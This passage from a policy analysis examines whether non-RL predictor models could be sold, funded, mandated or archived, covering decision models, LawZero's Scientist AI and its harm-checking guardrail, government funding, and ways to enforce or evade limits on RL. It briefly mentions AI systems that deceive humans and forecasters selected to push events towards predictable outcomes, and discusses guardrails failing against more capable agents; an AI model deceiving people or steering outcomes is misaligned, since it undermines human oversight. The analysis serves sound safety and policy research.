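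There is no sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading developer offered a non-RL model as a substitute during or after these pauses. This counts against the idea that an alarming failure would by itself lead laboratories to turn to predictors. But the pauses were a weak test, because they were short and customers could still use the models already on sale, so they did not need a predictor as a replacement. A court order that took agents off the market for six months would be a much better test of developers' willingness to offer one.

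The pauses made RL more expensive. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Pretraining doesn't require a model to run code or use tools, so it avoids much of this cost. If containment keeps getting harder, laboratories might move some compute back to pretraining, which would improve their base checkpoints whether or not they sold them.

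### Who has a motive to differ

Firms that customise models are the most obvious customers for base weights. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor found that lower pretraining loss reliably led to a better agent, so Cursor benefits from good open bases. More firms may soon need them because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It has turned away new customers since May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. But Cursor follows its extra pretraining with large-scale RL. Demand from such firms gives developers a reason to publish base weights, but very little reason to run a base model and even less to keep a non-RL tier up to date.

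Decision models are commercial products that work more like a predictor. They choose among answers that a programmer has listed in advance and give each a probability. TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives the example of a customer who complains about being charged twice for an order. The model assigns the message to the billing department with a probability of 0.95, and the shop's software can forward it automatically or ask a person to check. TypeSafe, Perplexity and Cloudflare all had such products before OpenAI.

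The market for decision models seems to be growing quickly. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) reports that in the week to 21 October, TypeSafe's Jev, launched in September, held the top two places among decision models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. OpenAI made its own version, the Decisions API, generally available on 22 October. It handles up to 400 questions per request, and OpenAI says it decides up to ten times faster than the same model through the standard API.

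A base model could do this work with little extra training, since it outputs probabilities directly. Long chains of thought, where RL helps most, are too slow for this work. The base model might even have an advantage if its probabilities were more reliable than an RL model's. Suppose a shop automatically forwards a message whenever the model gives a department a 95% probability of being the right one. If the model is right 95% of the time, 50 in every 1,000 forwarded messages go to the wrong department, compared with 150 if it is overconfident and right only 85% of the time.

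OpenAI nevertheless built its service on GPT-6 Luna, a small model from its main line that has almost certainly been through RL. How its rivals trained theirs is unclear. A developer can also correct an overconfident model by comparing its past probabilities with the results and adjusting later ones, so a predictor's advantage might not last. Low prices are another obstacle, since OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output. At that price, the 64-chip service would need to process about 17 trillion tokens a year to cover its rental, which favours small models over a 1-trillion-parameter base.

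Sellers of forecasts, by contrast, have few customers but valuable answers. At $100 per forecast, about 17,000 sales a year would pay for the chips. An insurer would still buy from whoever forecasts best, so the seller needs evidence that its predictor is more accurate than the model the insurer already uses, or at least makes different mistakes. Simulation may suit a predictor better. A company that wants to know how a thousand different people might react to a price rise needs a range of plausible answers, including rude and confused ones, and RL from human feedback could narrow that range.

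Academic and non-profit laboratories, such as those behind Olmo 3 and K2-V2, have reasons to publish base models even without sales, since other researchers can study and build on them. Running a service is harder for them than publishing a model. SemiAnalysis reports that cloud providers can now demand longer contracts and larger advance payments, terms that a company with billions in revenue can meet much more easily than a university department with a one-year grant.

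## Proposals to fund, mandate or preserve a predictor-only model

Developers may have little commercial reason to keep a non-RL model on sale. If so, a government or donor could pay for one, a law could restrict RL or require a predictor for some uses, or a public body could store the base checkpoints that developers already make. Funding has progressed furthest, with Canada and Germany promising up to 300 million Canadian dollars (CAD) for Scientist AI, a new kind of predictor that has not yet been shown to work. Storing base checkpoints would be much cheaper, and a limit on RL would be the hardest of these proposals to enforce.

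### How Scientist AI would work

In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the Scientist AI that he and his colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the design, which has three stages.

First, software rewrites the training text as statements that are either true or false. It labels measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and turns almost everything else into a record of who said what. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true because the Society made the claim. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability.

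Second, a neural network called the Predictor learns to give the probability of any statement in a given context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating on all the data. It can answer directly, or a second model, the Explainer, can suggest unobserved facts that bear on the question. The Predictor then averages over them:

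P(y) = P(z) × P(y if z) + P(not z) × P(y if not z)

Suppose the Predictor gives a 30% probability that the two sides in a ceasefire are holding secret talks. It gives the ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting six months if they are, and 40% if they are not. The weighted average is 52%, so a direct answer of 70% would be a contradiction, and training penalises such contradictions. Ordinary language models have no such training. *Latent Coherence* (2026), an outside test of frontier models on this kind of consistency, cites earlier work in which language models broke even simpler rules of probability.

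Third, a guardrail decides whether to release an answer. It compares the chance of some specified harm with and without the release:

added risk = logit(chance of harm if released) − logit(chance of harm if withheld)

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). If releasing an answer raised the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the added risk would be about 1.1, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. The same check could screen the actions of a separate agent.

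Scientist AI therefore differs from a base model, which predicts what somebody would write next, because its Predictor estimates whether a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so LawZero can't save money by building the full system on published base weights such as Kimi K2's. They do suggest fine-tuning an existing language model as an experiment. This may be what Bengio had in mind at the launch, when TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero would use open-source models to train its system.

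### Whether its training uses rewards

The Predictor learns by reducing a penalty that reaches zero only when its probabilities match the posterior. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that favours a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the training as rewarding hypotheses for how well they explain the data, never for their effects on the world.

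A forecast about a bank shows why the proposals exclude the effects of publishing a forecast. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody forecasts a failure, and publishing a forecast of q raises this to 10% + 0.6q. A forecast of 25% is self-consistent, since 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 25%. Some situations have more than one self-consistent forecast, and a developer that kept whichever model scored best after publication could select models that push events towards predictable outcomes. LawZero's design leaves the choice between self-consistent forecasts to separate software, which must follow explicit, audited criteria. Later outcomes may enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

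This rule puts LawZero at a competitive disadvantage. LawZero can't choose the best version of its Predictor by comparing how different versions performed in live use, which is an obvious way for other developers to improve a forecaster.

The Predictor looks like a non-RL model by the usual definition, since it learns from fixed data by reducing prediction error. The Explainer is harder to classify because the paper defines it as a trained model that proposes relevant statements but doesn't specify how to train it. One natural method would be to score each proposal by how much it helps the Predictor and make useful proposals more likely. That would be RL, even though it rewards good explanations rather than results in the world. The complete system could then meet every safety requirement its designers set and still not qualify as a non-RL model.

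### What LawZero has shown so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It specifies what the rewriting stage must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In its September funding announcement, LawZero still mostly described what the system "is expected to" do.

The main theoretical result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

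R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of error before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. But nobody can calculate either number directly. The case for a tiny R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users. If each error were independent and had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

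Errors in a neural network are often far from independent, though. A network that has learned something false about what harms people could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation a heuristic and say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the size of R remains an open empirical question.

Another objection matters more for policy advice. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the training data would be claims, with few confirmed facts from which the Predictor could learn what it means for a political statement to be true. It might learn to report what people generally say. The designers reply that the Explainer must include a claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it, so the Predictor always has to estimate whether the claim is true. They also expect true facts to explain many sources at once better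 than a separate explanation for each source would. They present this as an assumption to test.

In principle, the design might not make the model less capable. The paper argues that a good Predictor would retain everything needed to predict ordinary text, given the same architecture, data and compute as a standard language model. It doesn't estimate how much extra compute the rewriting and the Explainer would need.

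### What the money could buy

LawZero started with about US$30 million from backers that included the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the figure at $40 million, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. A grant from the Gates Foundation took the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources, though LawZero (2026) did not say how much.

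Government funding then far exceeded these gifts. On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced up to CAD 300 million for LawZero, covering research staff, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero (2026) names Hypertec and 5C as partners for the infrastructure. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's part at CAD 150 million and Germany's at €100 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressures. However, two governments could now supply most of its budget.

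At about 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the commitment is worth about US$215 million. If half of it went on chips, at the $3.68 to $7.99 an hour that SemiAnalysis and Sarı list for a B200, LawZero could afford 13 million to 29 million chip-hours. Most developers use the bulk of their compute for experiments, so perhaps a fifth of those hours, or about 3 million to 6 million, would go to the final training run.

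| Training run | Compute | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 pretraining (South Korea) | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.9 million |
| MAI-Base-1 pretraining | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 million |
| Scientist AI, on the assumptions above | 4 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 to 6 million |
| Grok 3, complete training | More than 10^26 FLOP | Not estimated |

The row for Scientist AI assumes that LawZero would use its chips as efficiently as Microsoft did. LawZero could then train a serious model, about the size of MAI-Base-1, but with less than a tenth of the compute used for Grok 3 in early 2025.

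This is a problem for the use LawZero emphasises most, as a guardrail. Bengio told The Guardian, as TRT World reports, that a guardrail has to be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. A Predictor a year behind might fail to predict what a new agent's plan would do. Bengio proposes to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at frontier scale. A weaker guardrail could also withhold approval whenever its predictions were uncertain, which would make the system less useful but keep it cautious. That works only if it assigns high uncertainty to the cases it can't predict well. The safety theorem doesn't cover failures of this kind, because it excludes harm from unintentional errors caused by too little data or compute.

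### Sovereign models as hosts

Several governments already pay for national language models, mainly to depend less on foreign suppliers. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one built under a South Korean government project. The model uses 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. The team planned for roughly 70 days on 512 B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours. Renting that much chip time would cost $3 million to $7 million, excluding staff and experiments.

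SK Telecom then trained the model with SFT, followed by several stages of RL. Its pipeline therefore produces two non-RL checkpoints under the loose definition, one before SFT and one after. A ministry could make saving and sharing both a condition of a company's grant, which would require almost no extra training. K2-V2's university developers, by contrast, stopped at SFT, and they used about three times as much pretraining compute as A.X K2.

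However, sovereign programmes also aim to produce agents. SK Telecom greatly increased the share of agentic and software-engineering data in pretraining and added synthetic reasoning data. A predictor taken from this pipeline would have been trained on a lot of material chosen for a different purpose. But a second pretraining run with more history and news would cost only a few million dollars in chip time, which a government that valued independent advice could afford.

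Canada and Germany backed LawZero partly for reasons of sovereignty. Their joint declaration of February 2026 had already named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The alliance it describes is meant to reduce strategic dependence on others' technology. Governments may therefore pay for a predictor even if they are not persuaded that RL is dangerous.

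### Limits on RL and on autonomy

A government could instead require ministries to consult a predictor before certain decisions, which would create demand directly. The rule would be easy to enforce on the ministries, and a small service would be enough to meet it. However, officials might treat the forecasts as a formality unless someone published how accurate they had been. A cap on autonomy, such as a ban on AI systems that act without a person's approval, would do little for predictors, because an RL-trained model that only gives advice would also comply.

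A limit on RL would instead slow the leading models that predictors trail. If a non-RL tier followed Epoch AI's fitted trend for non-reasoning models, it would fall about seven months further behind each year. A limit that cut the best models' gains from 14 points a year to 8 would reduce that to three months a year. It would also slow progress in the areas where RL helps most, such as software and mathematics.

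The closest developed plan is a broader international agreement, drafted by Aaron Scher and colleagues in 2025, to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence by controlling chips and restricting research. Companies could keep serving existing models but would have to stop research that advances the frontier. Such a halt would freeze the gap between agents and predictors, and could narrow it only if work on predictors were allowed to continue.

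*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions. It doesn't propose limiting RL or say which research a treaty should ban, but inspectors could use many of the same methods to enforce a limit on RL. Scher's rough guess is that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

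### How an inspector could recognise RL

Anyone who can see the code and the chips can tell pretraining from RL. The table lists the main signs. An RL run also has to keep sending new weights to the chips that generate answers.

| What the inspector checks | Pretraining | RL | Imitating an RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training text | Stored before the run | The model writes it during the run | Stored before the run |
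| Scores for the model's answers | None | Yes | None |
| Use of chips | Nearly all update the weights | Many generate answers (4,096 of 4,864 in Microsoft's largest job) | Nearly all update the weights |

Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Treaty officials could also work full-time inside AI companies, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978. Checking only a model's answers would be much weaker. Bengio and colleagues concede that, even for their own design, outsiders would find it hard to confirm from a model's behaviour that its training had ignored consequences.

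The last column of the table shows how a developer could evade the rule. The developer could run RL on one model, save its reasoning traces, and train a second model to imitate them. Training the second model would use the same kind of code as pretraining. A million traces of 10,000 tokens each take up about 40 gigabytes, so someone could carry them out of a country on a memory stick. If the developer could collect traces from an open RL-trained model, it might not need to train its own.

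RL itself can also pass as imitation. In its simplest form, an RL update follows this average over the model's answers:

average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the answer)]

The gradient is the change in the weights that would raise an answer's probability fastest. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, only the correct answers contribute to the update, which points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those answers. A developer could generate answers on one set of machines, filter them on another and run SFT on a third, without any machine running a recognisable RL program.

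A regulator could also restrict the data, requiring developers to prove that none of a predictor's training text came from RL-trained models. Scher's methods include reviewing training data, keeping records and testing for unexplained jumps in ability. An inspector could also rerun a short stretch of training to check that the recorded data produced the next checkpoint. But the open web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so the rule would have to allow some of it, and developers would argue over how much. Jumps in ability would be suspicious but not conclusive, since imitation alone can cause large ones.

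Small RL runs could also escape detection. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the advances used in two leading 2024 models were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. By the earlier estimate, eight H100s, even at a tenth of their peak speed, could have completed the whole RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the version of Phi-4-reasoning that Microsoft trained with RL, in less than a day. But Scher argues that many ideas have to be tested at large scale, where chips are easier to detect. This is more reassuring about research into new methods than about RL, whose methods are already public.

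A ban would also be hard to word. A ban on every use of a reward might cover Scientist AI's Explainer, while developers would say that a ban only on rewards for effects in the world did not apply to training on mathematics problems. Even a well-drafted rule would need inspectors with authority in several countries. In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a world body to oversee the AI industry, as TVN24 reports, though this was not a proposal about RL.

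### Keeping and depositing base checkpoints

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of models that it releases or uses heavily in-house. This would include a base checkpoint if starting RL from it counts as heavy use, but probably not if "use" means running the model to do work. The promise covers only storage, so it gives outside researchers and ministries no right to run the weights. OpenAI let some researchers use GPT-4's base model but did not promise to keep it.

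A deposit scheme could combine the two. Developers would give a national laboratory or library an encrypted copy of each base model they finished and the software needed to run it. The agreement would name the conditions for opening the copy, such as a court order that took agents off the market, the developer's bankruptcy, or a fixed date. If the developer and the depositary each held part of the key, neither could open the copy alone. Where mid-training includes reasoning traces from other models, the deposit should also include an earlier checkpoint for users who want the stricter kind of predictor.

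Storing three copies of a 1-trillion-parameter model would cost only $1,800 a year, assuming a price of $25 per terabyte per month. Protecting them would cost far more, because a base model has no trained refusals and a depositary that held several would be an attractive target for thieves. Running a model would require chips and staff, but only after its release.

The most serious objection is that deposited models would be out of date, though regular deposits would limit the lag. If a developer trained a new base model each year and deposited it at once, the newest copy would be six months old on average, or eighteen months old if outsiders had to wait a year to use it. The depositary could update an old base model on world events with some further next-token training. The updated model would still be much worse than current agents at long tasks, but it could be good enough for a second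 opinion on a forecast.

Inspectors could enforce a rule requiring developers to deposit a model's pre-RL weights more easily than a ban on RL. Before starting RL, the developer would file a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. Anyone could later confirm that the deposited file matched the fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't prove how the developer had trained the weights, so an inspector would still need the training records, but only to check one model on one date.

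### How the routes compare

| Route | Likely capability | Cost | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Unproven, with compute for about one MAI-Base-1 | Up to CAD 300 million | Terms of the funding |
| Checkpoints from sovereign programmes | Similar to recent open base models | Little beyond the existing programme | Condition of the grant |
| Limit on RL | Slows the best models and doesn't improve predictors | Lost progress, plus inspectors | Hard, because developers can imitate RL-trained models |
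| Deposit of base checkpoints | As good as the newest base deposited | Storage is cheap, security is not | Easy to check the file, harder to check its history |

Neither LawZero nor Scher proposes that a leading developer keep a frontier-scale non-RL tier up to date and on sale. Bengio's hope of training Scientist AI at frontier scale comes closest, but it would need a new kind of model and far more compute than LawZero can now afford. Deposits from the leading laboratories could supply stronger predictors sooner and for much less money, since the pretraining is already paid for. The laboratories would lose some control over their most valuable files, though, so they would probably refuse unless a law or a large customer required it. A government would find it easier to start with developers it already funds.
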